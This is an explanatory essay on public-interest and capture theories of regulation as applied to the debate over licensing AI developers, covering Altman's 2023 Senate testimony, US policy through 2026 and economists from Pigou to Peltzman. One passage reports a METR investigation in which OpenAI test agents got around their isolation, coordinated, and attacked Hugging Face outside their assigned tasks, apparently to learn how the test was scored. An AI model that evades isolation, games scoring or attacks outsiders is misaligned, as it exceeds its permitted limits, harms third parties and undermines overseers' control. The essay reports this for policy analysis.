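# Public-Interest and Capture Theories of Regulation in the Debate over AI Licensing

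## The proposal to license AI developers and the dispute over its motives

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), licensing means a rule that requires government permission before an activity such as training or releasing a powerful model, and lets the government withdraw that permission later. Economists have long disagreed about whether such rules protect the public or the firms that already hold licences. Their disagreement became part of the AI policy debate after 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee that the government should consider licensing his industry.

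### The hearing of May 2023

The witnesses alongside Altman were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI systems. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman is the first to bring up licensing. In his opening statement, he suggested a mix of licensing and testing requirements for models "above a threshold of capabilities".

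Senator Lindsey Graham noted that nuclear power plants need a licence from a federal commission and asked whether AI tools should need one too. Altman said yes. Senator John Kennedy then asked each witness which two or three rules they would impose. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also proposed safety tests that a model must pass before release, for example on whether it can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers, and audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. He conceded to Senator Mazie Hirono that none of this was needed for the models of 2023. He wanted it in place as developers approached artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

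Marcus also wanted a new cabinet-level agency, modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A developer would have to argue that a product's benefits outweigh its harms, and qualified outside scientists would check the argument before the product reached something like 100 million people. The agency would then monitor the product and could recall it.

Montgomery dissented. She said IBM favoured "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, such as in elections, rather than for the technology itself. Asked whether the country needed a new agency, she said, "I don't think so." She said some AI tools could potentially need a licence, and when Senator Cory Booker pressed her later, she agreed that she could imagine the need for a specialised monitoring body. Two established companies therefore gave the Senate different advice on the same morning, which shows that the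 industry had no single position.

The senators had suspicions of their own. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. Peter Welch, who had already decided that an agency was necessary, asked what its perils would be. Altman answered that it might slow American firms and let China move ahead, and that it might impose a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". Marcus added "regulatory capture", by which he meant requirements that look like action but do nothing except keep out small players. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, objected more broadly that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and preferred to let injured people sue. Richard Blumenthal, the chair, worried that rules can "enable the big guys to get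 bigger", and that company scientists would outmaneuver an agency that lacked expertise.

Marcus was describing the cost of compliance, Hawley the loyalties of regulators, and Blumenthal, in his second remark, their competence. One exchange touched on both loyalty and competence. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had proposed. Altman replied that he loved his current job, but that OpenAI would be happy to recommend people who were qualified. The exchange was lighthearted, but an agency that relied on the leading firm to tell it whom to hire would be close to the problem Hawley described.

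Kennedy then asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman answered that he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. This is some evidence about his motives, since without equity he lacked the most direct way to profit from a rule that raised OpenAI's value. It is not evidence about the company's motives, however. OpenAI had outside investors, and Marcus had told the senators that it was by then largely beholden to Microsoft. Executives also want their companies to win for reasons unrelated to owning shares.

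### The accusation and the threshold

Licensing can protect incumbents, the firms already established in a market, and critics immediately accused OpenAI, itself an incumbent, of seeking it for that reason. OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4, its latest model, before release, so it already employed people who could do the sort of work a licensing agency would demand. Newcomers would have to hire such people, and because this cost would burden them much more than OpenAI, it would be a barrier to entry.

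Altman's answer, given at the hearing, was that the rules should apply only above a threshold. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where to draw it, Altman said the easiest measure would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, though the figure would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model can do, such as influence a person's behaviour or beliefs or help create novel biological agents. Startups, individual researchers and open-source projects (which publish their models for others to use and modify) would continue below the threshold under a different framework. He told Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. OpenAI took the same approach internationally on 22 May 2023, when, according to the law firm Pillsbury, it called for a world authority with powers to inspect and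 restrict AI systems above a capability threshold.

The threshold protects university groups and small firms that never intend to train a leading model. It does much less for a startup that hopes to overtake OpenAI, which would have to cross the threshold at about the moment it became a serious rival. Altman told Booker that only a small number of companies would have the resources to train frontier models, those at the limit of current capability, and he saw some benefit in having fewer firms to monitor. The threshold's effect also depends heavily on its wording. Marcus had already cited research at the hearing in which chatbots of the day shifted their users' opinions, so a literal reading of Altman's first example might have covered models that were far from the frontier.

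### What a licence would cover

The witnesses used one word for several arrangements, and the arrangements would bear on competition in different ways.

A *developer licence* applies to the company. Altman's licence for an "effort" comes closest to this, as does the power to put a careless firm out of business, which Graham wanted. The company qualifies by showing that it has adequate security, staff and procedures, and can then build several models under the same licence. Most of the cost comes at the start, when a new company has the least money.

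A *model licence* covers a product, as in Marcus's comparison with the FDA. The developer has to apply again for each new system, and delay becomes the main burden. Incumbents face it too, especially those that release new systems often. Revoking the licence takes one model off the market but leaves the company in business.

An *evaluator licence* applies to a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or audits its safety practices. No witness asked for one in May 2023, but the independent audits Altman proposed would require someone to decide which auditors qualify. Licensing evaluators restricts developers only if another rule requires them to use a licensed evaluator. It also creates a separate route to capture. If the developer picks and pays its evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to be lenient. If the government licenses only a few evaluators,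 those few have an interest in keeping others out.

Disclosure laws differ from licensing because they let a developer release a model without official approval. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents, and developers that break these laws can face penalties. Voluntary commitments are weaker still, because a company can abandon them without breaking any rule. The main American example is the accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

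### The American position in December 2026

On the day of the 2023 hearing, Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping new rules for AI. Three and a half years later, the federal government still does not license AI developers or their models.

The current system is a voluntary review, which President Donald Trump set up on 2 June 2026 through the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which systems are "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their skill at cyber operations. Participating developers can ask whether a model in development is covered, and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order uses a capability threshold of the kind Altman preferred, but the threshold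 covers only cyber capabilities, and developers do not need the government's permission to release a model that meets it.

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Some officials had earlier likened the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", and Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* interprets the clause as forbidding that approach. That is right as a description of the administration's policy, but the clause's legal effect is narrower. It prevents officials from reading a licensing power into the section, but it cannot stop Congress from creating a licence by statute. The accounting firm EY likewise judged that mandatory preclearance would probably require legislation, with an exception for the government's own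 purchasing policy. According to Pillsbury (2026), the final text was reportedly edited to address industry concerns.

The voluntary route has not ended the argument about incumbents. In early August the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, met officials at the White House to go over the draft review framework. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it and that only a select group of companies would know the details. Smaller labs were unhappy about this, according to the headline of Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). On 9 September, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of policy advocates asked the president to release the text. They had a point, and it bears on competition as well as openness,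 because a firm cannot prepare for a standard that only its larger rivals have read.

At the unveiling of the September accord that followed, the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of the terms as "police yourselves". The accord had no dates until December, when the six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to those listed by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum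 internal standards for those controls, and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), however, summarizes the White House's proposals to Congress as including no new regulatory body and having federal law override state AI laws.

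### Two theories and three questions

The people who argue over Altman's testimony mostly repeat, knowingly or not, one of two explanations of regulation that the legal scholar Posner compared in *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974).

Public-interest theory holds that governments regulate in response to public demand to correct inefficient or unfair market practices. Under this theory, an AI licence is a remedy for market failure, in which private bargains leave society worse off than it could be, for example because people outside the bargain would suffer much of the harm from an accident.

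Capture theory holds that governments supply regulation in response to demand from interest groups, which compete with one another to maximise their members' incomes. The regulated industry is the group usually suspected of obtaining the regulation, although in the economist George Stigler's version other organised groups can obtain it too.

Public-interest theory and capture theory both try to explain why regulation exists and what it does. The dispute over Altman began with a different question, why he asked for AI developers to be licensed, and it has confused the three questions ever since.

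Altman's answer about equity bears on his motives for proposing licensing, as does a remark by Marcus, who was not an ally. Marcus told the senators that, sitting next to Altman, he could see that Altman was sincere about the dangers. But a sincere person can still propose a rule that suits his company, and the public may need a rule even if its proposer is cynical. Proposers also change their minds, as Altman did about licensing in 2025.

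A legislature may enact a licensing bill for reasons other than those of the companies that support it, because lawmakers have purposes of their own and several groups usually want the same bill. Posner, a critic of public-interest theory, observed that railroads had supported the first federal act to regulate them, in 1887, but he did not consider this decisive because other groups had also supported the act.

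Hawley's complaint about agencies concerns whom a rule benefits once it is in operation, and it could be true of an agency that Congress created with good intentions. Posner describes one way this might happen, in which a legislature takes a strong interest in a problem, sets up an agency, and then has less and less time to supervise it as other business arrives. Conversely, a rule that incumbents lobbied for could keep rivals out and still prevent accidents.

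The charge against OpenAI rests on an inference from who asked for the licence, the first question, to whom the licence would serve, the third. The inference may well be correct, but it needs evidence about how licensing works in practice. No such evidence exists yet for AI in the United States, because no federal agency has ever issued or refused such a licence, so it has to come from industries that governments have licensed for decades.

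## The public-interest case: licensing as a remedy for market failure

### Pigou's argument

Public-interest arguments for an AI licence start from an idea that the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou set out in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He compared an investment's return to the investor with its return to society as a whole. The two differ when selling a service also helps or harms people outside the sale, and it is impractical to charge them for the benefit or make the seller compensate them for the harm. Economists now call such an effect an externality. One of Pigou's examples was factory smoke, which cost a town money in laundry and damaged buildings. A factory that pays nothing for its smoke will produce too much of it, and Pigou thought the state could correct this, most obviously with a tax.

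The argument also covers benefits to outsiders, where the remedy is a subsidy. Pigou's most important example was scientific research, whose discoveries benefit people who don't pay for them. AI developers can claim some benefits of this kind, so counting only the harm they might do to outsiders is unfair to them.

Pigou accepted direct control as well as taxes where the relations between the people affected were complicated, as in town planning. But he did not count an established firm's loss of business to a better competitor as a social cost, since customers gain what the firm loses. He therefore thought it a fallacy to refuse licences to motor buses to protect a city's trams. By the same reasoning, a government may refuse to license an AI model because it is dangerous, but not because it would take customers from OpenAI.

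Pigou held that a market failure created only a prima facie case for government intervention, because officials may know too little and are also exposed to "sectional pressure and to personal corruption by private interest". He hoped that expert commissions, whose members served long terms and did not depend on voters, would largely avoid these faults. One of his models was the American commission that regulated the railways.

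Pigou was explaining when intervention could help, not why legislatures pass laws. Someone can therefore accept a Pigouvian argument for licensing AI and still expect Congress to write a bad licensing law. The label "public-interest theory" came later, largely from critics. In *The Public Interest Theory of Regulation*, Hantke-Domas (2003) argues that the theory may not exist as such, and that what Stigler and Posner described under that name resembles the rationale for regulation in welfare economics, the field Pigou helped to found.

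### The failures claimed for frontier AI

The public-interest case for licensing rests mainly on harm to outsiders, and since July 2026 its supporters have had a real example to cite. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of AI agents' ability to exploit software flaws, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. METR found that agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

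The attack was an externality in Pigou's sense, because Hugging Face had not agreed to be a target. But two facts weaken it as an argument for licensing. First, although METR studied the agents' behaviour and not Hugging Face's losses, courts can help a victim that is a single company and knows who attacked it. Second, the attack happened during internal testing, so a licence required only for release would not have prevented it. To prevent another such attack through licensing, a government would have to license development or testing too.

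The incident is better evidence for another claimed market failure, that developers know far more about their models than buyers or regulators do. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators spent six days on its premises, at its invitation. METR said that OpenAI was very forthcoming and that METR stood by its own conclusions. It also disclosed that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again had affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. A regulator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing access.

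Supporters of licensing also argue that competition pushes developers to cut safety work. A firm that spends two extra months on tests may lose customers to a rival that does not. Every firm might accept the delay if its rivals had to accept it too, but none wants to go first, and a common rule would solve that problem. This failure is harder to show than the others, since a firm also loses customers if its models cause problems, but that incentive is weakest where the people harmed are not customers.

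### Why not rely on lawsuits or a tax?

If developers had to pay for all the harm they caused, they would have good reason to prevent it even without a licensing requirement. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Hawley preferred lawsuits to an agency for roughly this reason. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), the Harvard legal scholar Steven Shavell worked out when that approach fails.

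In his model a firm spends an amount *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that would cause harm *h*. Society does best when the firm minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

*x + p(x)h*

A firm that faces only lawsuits minimises something else:

*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

Here *q* is the chance that victims sue and *y* is the value of the firm's assets. The two expressions are equal only if victims are certain to sue and the firm can pay in full. Otherwise the firm takes too little care. Shavell noted that potential harm often exceeds what a party could pay, "even if the party is a large firm".

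The gap between the harm a developer risks causing and the liability it faces can be large. Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer $3 billion but carries a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and that the developer has assets of $50 billion. The expected harm is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. The developer cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is at most 1% of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion. It releases the model because it expects to gain at least $2.5 billion, although the expected net loss to society is $7 billion.

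The result depends heavily on the 1% chance of disaster. If the chance were 0.1%, the expected harm would be $1 billion and the release would be worthwhile. It would also be worthwhile at 1% if users gained more than $7 billion beyond what they paid, and a regulator who blocked it would then be doing harm.

Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap. If insurers charged 1% of the sum insured, the developer would abandon the release once the law required about $300 billion of cover. Insurers probably would not offer that much against a risk with almost no claims history.

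A tax is a more serious alternative to a licence. In the example, a $10 billion tax, equal to the expected harm, would stop the release. The developer's limited assets would not weaken the tax as they weaken liability, because the state collects it before any accident. But the state would have to estimate the probability of disaster for each model. A flat tax on every frontier model would avoid the estimate, but it would not reward developers for making their models safer. A licensing agency has the cruder task of deciding whether a model has passed certain tests and has certain safeguards. This is probably the best reason to prefer a licence to a tax, though it partly hides the problem of estimating risk, since somebody must still decide what counts as a pass.

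Regulation in Shavell's model is close to a licence, because a firm must meet a standard before it may act. The regulator cannot see how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard to suit the average firm. Safer firms then spend too much on care and riskier ones too little. Supporters of AI licensing cite developers' superior knowledge as a market failure, but in the model that knowledge is the main reason to prefer liability, which leaves decisions about care to the people who know most. Supporters therefore need to show either that the possible harms are so large compared with developers' assets that liability barely works, or that compulsory testing would give the regulator much of what developers know.

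Shavell also found that liability and regulation usually work best together. Liability gives the riskier firms a reason to exceed the official standard, so the standard can be lower than it would be if regulation were used alone. Liability adds nothing only when it is very weak.

### The proposals of 2023 and 2026

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out an early and detailed version of the case in July 2023, two months after Altman testified. It called for safety standards for frontier models, registration and reporting so that governments could see what developers were doing, and some means of enforcement, with licences as one option. It argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model after release. The contributors came from universities and policy institutes, but also from OpenAI,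 Google DeepMind and Microsoft. This raises the same suspicion that Altman faced, although the soundness of the argument about outsiders doesn't depend on who makes it.

By 2026 the most prominent supporter of binding rules was Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) explains why the company had until then asked mainly for disclosure laws. He argues that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, a point he credits to Friedrich Hayek, and that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take. A law written then might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real risks. He thinks the situation has changed, chiefly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models pose real cybersecurity risks.

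Amodei now wants rules modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Qualified third parties would test models above a threshold of computing power. They would assess whether a model could assist cyberattacks or the making of biological weapons, whether humans could lose control of it, and whether it could automate research that would make these dangers worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk proved unacceptable.

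Anthropic (2026) proposed such a law in a policy framework published in June. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to engage an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's risk report.

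The comparison with aviation is loose, because an airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers, while a developer under the framework would not have to wait for permission. An agency could step in if the developer had skipped a required report, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if either the developer's or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. Possible remedies include fines and a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the fault. Anthropic offers these powers as options for policymakers to choose from. None is licensing in the strict sense of prior permission, although the framework suggests exploring licences for evaluators.

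The money thresholds fit the public-interest case imperfectly. They spare small competitors, which counts against the charge that large firms want such rules to burden small ones. But by Shavell's reasoning, lawsuits deter small firms with dangerous models least, because those firms have the least to lose. Exempting small firms makes sense only if they cannot afford to train dangerous models. Anthropic concedes that the computing power needed to train such models may fall, and says a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

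The framework follows Shavell more closely on liability. Compliance would not give developers immunity from lawsuits, and a company that wanted only to protect itself would presumably have asked for some immunity.

### Posner's objections

The arguments so far are about what governments ought to do. In Posner's 1974 review of the evidence, public-interest theory did badly as an explanation of what they actually do. If it were right, Posner reasoned, governments would mainly regulate industries that are highly concentrated or that impose large costs or benefits on outsiders, but some fifteen years of research had found no such pattern. He saw nothing peculiar about air travel that required the government to set fares and decide which airlines could operate, and he thought the same of trucking, taxis and stockbroking. There was considerable evidence, he wrote, that even the act that created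 Pigou's model commission had as one of its main purposes shoring up the railroads' cartels.

Most of these examples concern control over prices and entry. Amodei's comparison is with aircraft certification, a different kind of rule in the same industry, and the case that crashes harm outsiders is much stronger than the case that cheap fares do. Posner would not have accepted this as a complete answer, since he remarked that scholars increasingly doubted the danger of market failure in drug and product safety too. But Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, later judged that society's choices between lawsuits and safety rules were broadly rational, since the heavily regulated activities, especially those that threaten health or the environment, tended to be the ones where lawsuits work poorly. Although Shavell did not test this broad judgment statistically, it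 suggests that public-interest theory explains safety rules better than it explains fare-setting.

Posner's other main objection was that nobody had explained how a public need becomes a statute, whereas economists can explain how self-interested buyers and sellers arrive at an efficient result. A voter may recognise that a policy serves the public and still prefer one that serves him better, and a policy that helps 51% of voters may do far greater harm to the other 49%. Posner considered two possible explanations. One, suggested by the economist Ronald Coase, was that people behave more morally as voters than as shoppers, because someone who votes to exploit others can hardly avoid noticing it. The other was that politicians in two dominant parties might face so little competition that they could impose their own idea of the public interest. Neither explanation predicts which market failures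 will lead to a law.

The objection has force in the case of AI. A catastrophe would hurt people everywhere, most of whom don't follow AI policy closely, while the costs of a licence would fall on a few companies that do. Congress might therefore fail to act even if licensing were needed, so the absence of a federal licence in December 2026 does not show whether it is needed. Amodei does propose a mechanism of sorts, in that he believes visible risks and a public backlash have made policymakers unusually willing to act. He calls this a window of opportunity, and Posner's account of how legislators lose interest in a problem suggests that it could close.

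Posner conceded that the rival theory that interest groups obtain regulation for themselves becomes "rather incredible" when pushed to its logical extreme. It leaves no room for a society that worries about interest groups and builds institutions to resist them, such as an independent judiciary. Several of Anthropic's suggestions aim to provide such resistance. Evaluators could draw on pooled funds rather than depend on the developer under review, and the agency could assign them at random. The agency might also have to go to court for every penalty. Posner's analysis especially supports this requirement, since he thought courts were much better protected from interest groups than agencies.

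### A remedy, but not necessarily a licence

Some people who accept that AI needs a regulator still oppose licensing. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, called instead for binding standards and a dedicated federal agency to enforce them in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). He argued that a licence by nature excludes others and enriches its holder. He had overseen more than three million licences to use the airwaves, and had seen the public duties attached to broadcast licences weakened at the industry's request. He also expected freely available open models to undermine an AI licence, much as pirate radio stations evade the FCC.

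Wheeler's experience counts for a good deal, but the comparison with airwaves is flawed because AI models, as he points out, are not scarce. A licence to use airwaves has to shut other people out, while an AI safety licence could go to every developer that met the standard. Open models are a more serious problem because those below the threshold would escape the licence altogether, which is why Wheeler wanted standards to apply to all AI providers.

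Wheeler's favourite example of a good standard covered the talking toy Tickle Me Elmo, which emitted a weak radio signal and therefore had to meet FCC criteria. The criteria governed the toy's effects on other users of the airwaves and left its design to the manufacturer. If a rule of this kind forbids anyone to sell a product until an official has certified it, the certificate is a licence for the product. Wheeler therefore objects mainly to the developer licence that Altman proposed. A set of safety tests that any company's model could take and pass would address much of his objection, provided the cost of taking them did not keep companies out.

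## The capture case: Stigler, Posner and Peltzman on whom regulation serves

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, thought keeping new companies out of an industry was often the main purpose of regulation. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which "is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but believed his theory could explain them too.

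### What an industry wants from the state

Stigler started from the state's power to coerce. A government can tax people and make firms act, or stop acting, without their consent. No private company has that power, so an industry benefits greatly if it can direct how the state uses it. Stigler thought an industry might want four things from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, control over substitutes and complements, and price-fixing. Butter producers, for example, would like the state to suppress margarine, a substitute, and encourage the production of bread, a complement.

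Of these, cash is less attractive than it may seem, because a subsidy draws in newcomers who claim a share of it. Stigler's example was the American system of quotas on imported oil, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, although the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive. He thought refiners preferred quotas because they would have had to share cash with every new refiner. Posner objected that the government could simply have limited the payments to existing companies, so the example is less convincing than it looks.

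Stigler hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will seek to control entry. He noted that the federal board in charge of airlines had not allowed a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. In interstate trucking, the number of licensed carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, while the freight they hauled grew immensely.

Democracies often accept rules that cost the public more than they bring the industry. Stigler's explanation is that learning about a policy takes time and money. If a rule costs each household a few dollars a year, few households will find it worthwhile to study the rule, let alone campaign over it. A company with millions at stake will do both. Voters also choose representatives who decide hundreds of issues, so a politician can't win office just by winning over people who mildly dislike oil quotas, farm subsidies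 and unnecessary navy shipyards. The industries that benefit can offer a party votes, campaign money and jobs for party workers.

Industries have trouble organising too, because each firm would benefit from a favourable law whether or not it helped pay for the lobbying (the free-rider problem). Stigler conjectured that concentrated industries, those with few firms, could put more resources into a campaign, but he admitted that economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups behave.

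Stigler also expected industries to get less from regulation than they wanted, because official procedures cause delay, outsiders gain a say, and small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the original oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily oil needs, while the largest could import only 3.8%.

### Trucks and barbers

Stigler tested the theory in two areas. The first was the weight limits that every American state set for trucks in the early 1930s. He asked whether the limits matched the interests of the groups affected. Farmers with trucks wanted high limits, while railroads wanted low ones, especially where their average haul was short, because trucks competed best over short distances. The public wanted to protect its roads, so Stigler expected states with better roads to allow heavier trucks.

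All three factors were related to the limits in the expected direction. Together they accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler called all three statistically significant, though by his own figures road quality was not significant for six-wheel trucks.

His other test is closer to AI licensing, and its results were weaker. For each of 11 occupations, including barbers, lawyers and embalmers, he recorded the year in which each state first regulated entry. He expected licences to come earlier where the occupation formed a larger share of the workforce, and so had more votes, and where more of its members lived in large cities, which made them easier to organise. Of his 22 estimates, nine were statistically significant, all in the expected direction. Many of the other 13 went in the opposite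 direction. The two factors never explained more than a third of the variation between states, and for embalmers less than 1%.

Stigler described these results as "not robust" and partly blamed crude data. For instance, he had measured barbers' numbers in 1930, although 14 states had licensed them by 1910. He then compared licensed and unlicensed occupations. Members of licensed occupations had higher incomes and worked less often for businesses, which would have reason to oppose licences that raised wages. But neither size nor concentration in cities distinguished the two groups, and Stigler claimed only "a modicum" of further support.

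A more basic problem is that both tests could have come out the same way even if legislatures had been serving the public. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that states with long rail hauls may have been sparsely populated. Heavy trucks endanger fewer people in such states, so a legislature that cared only about safety would also have allowed them. Similarly, states may have licensed an occupation early where it had many members and customers because bad practitioners could do the most harm there.

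Carrigan and Coglianese also thought Stigler's language exaggerated the power of business. Companies often oppose costly rules and lose. In *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal rulemaking from 2009 to 2012, gave the example of a 2014 rule requiring rearview cameras in new cars. The government adopted it over car companies' strenuous opposition, at a projected cost of more than $600 million a year. A theory in which incumbents obtain barriers to entry also has trouble explaining why they later lose them. Within about a decade of Stigler's article, the United States had removed many of the controls on airlines and trucking that he had used as evidence.

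The argument about incentives still holds, since it doesn't depend on the example of the barbers. It gives good reason to suspect that a licensing law will favour organised groups, but the suspicion has to be checked against each law.

### Obtained at the start or taken over later

Before Stigler, some political scientists had argued that an industry gradually comes to dominate the agency that regulates it. The word "capture" fits this account well, but Posner thought the account left too much unexplained. He asked why an industry strong enough to take over an agency could not prevent the agency's creation, and why the industry should have to wait for an existing agency when it could ask the legislature for a helpful one.

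Some industries did ask for regulation. AT&T pressed for state regulation because it wanted to end competition among telephone companies. The federal railroad commission even seems to have done the opposite of what the takeover story predicts. Posner judged that later amendments to its founding act, such as one that let the commission set maximum rates, were if anything less favourable to the railroads than the original.

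The distinction matters for AI because the two problems need different remedies. Independent funding for an agency, or limits on its hiring from the industry, might prevent a later takeover. They would do little about a statute that set unnecessary requirements from the start, because even an honest agency would have to enforce them.

Sam Peltzman, a Chicago economist who developed Stigler's theory, came to think that it worked much better for existing agencies. He wrote in ProMarket (2021) that industries often, perhaps mainly, resist new regulation, then play a prominent part in running it once they can't avoid it. He had seen how hard change is to predict. In 1971 he worked on a White House plan to deregulate rail and truck freight, which Gerald Ford, then the House minority leader, killed because truckers and their union had frightened his members. Ford revived the plan as president,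 and within about five years all of it was law. Peltzman argued that inflation and failing railroads had made the old system too expensive to keep. That is plausible, but Stigler's theory would not have predicted it in 1971.

### Which group wins?

Posner also complained that the term "capture" leaves unclear who captures the agency. The railroad commission regulated truckers and barge lines as well as railroads, and a gain for one was often a loss for another. Large airlines had different interests from regional ones. An AI agency would face the same conflict if it regulated both companies that sell access to their models and companies that publish theirs for anyone to download.

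Regulation can also benefit organised groups of customers. Posner had argued in earlier work that some of its standard features, such as a railroad's duty to serve all comers, are best explained as benefits for such groups. An industry and its larger customers might share the gains, with the industry getting some monopoly profit and the customers getting cheaper or better service, while unorganised consumers pay for both.

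He preferred Stigler's version because it allowed for winners of this kind and treated regulation as a product with supply and demand. But it did not make clear which industries would obtain regulation. A concentrated industry can organise easily, because there are few firms to bring together and each knows that the campaign may collapse without it. But having few firms also makes it easier to keep prices up by private agreement, so they need regulation less. Farmers, by contrast, are too numerous to form a cartel on their own, so they need the state's help more, and they have many votes to offer in return.

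Posner observed that many regulated industries were either extremely concentrated or extremely fragmented, though one might conclude from the theory that moderately concentrated industries are the most likely to obtain regulation. The theory could explain both extremes. A monopoly that obtained regulation must have wanted protection from entrants or substitutes, and 10,000 small firms needed to contribute only $1 each to match a 10-firm industry whose members gave $1,000 each. Posner called the theory "so spongy" that almost any observation could be reconciled with it.

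Showing that a law benefits some group proves only that interest groups matter. To support Stigler's theory, a researcher must show that it would have predicted which group would benefit. Posner knew of only three attempts to do this, two of them by Stigler, and he thought that only the study on trucks clearly succeeded.

### Peltzman's compromise

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, replaced the single winner with a politician who shares out the gains. A regulator chooses a price *p* to maximise political support:

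*M(p, π)*

Here *π* is the industry's profit. Support falls as the price rises, because consumers object, and rises with profit, because producers are grateful. The regulator cannot choose the two separately, since profit depends on the price and on the cost of production *c*:

*π = f(p, c)*

The best price for the regulator is the one at which

*M<sub>π</sub> · f<sub>p</sub> = −M<sub>p</sub>*

The left side is the profit from a small price rise, multiplied by the support that each dollar of profit earns. The right side is the support that the price rise loses among consumers. The support gained from one more dollar of profit must therefore equal the support lost from the price rise needed to earn it.

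The regulator will therefore not set the monopoly price. Profit peaks at that price, so a small cut costs the producers almost nothing, but consumers still welcome it. For a similar reason, the regulator usually won't push the price all the way down to cost, as long as producers reward the first dollars of profit.

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from Peltzman. Suppose that buyers demand 100 − *p* units, that each unit costs 20 to make, and that

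*M = ln(profit) + ln(consumer surplus)*

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most that buyers would have paid and what they pay. The regulator then chooses a price of 40.

| | Competition | Regulation | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Profit | 0 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Consumer surplus | 3,200 | 1,800 | 800 |

Raising the price from 40 to 41 would add about 40 to profit and take about 60 from consumer surplus. Each change is about one-thirtieth of its respective total, so with this formula the gain and loss in support cancel out. A regulator who cared more about consumers would choose a lower price.

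A regulated price of 40 can seem to support either theory of regulation, even if the regulator's motive is the same in both cases. If the industry was competitive before, regulation doubled the price and gave producers a profit of 1,200, which looks like capture. If it was a monopoly, regulation cut the price by a third, which looks like protection of the public.

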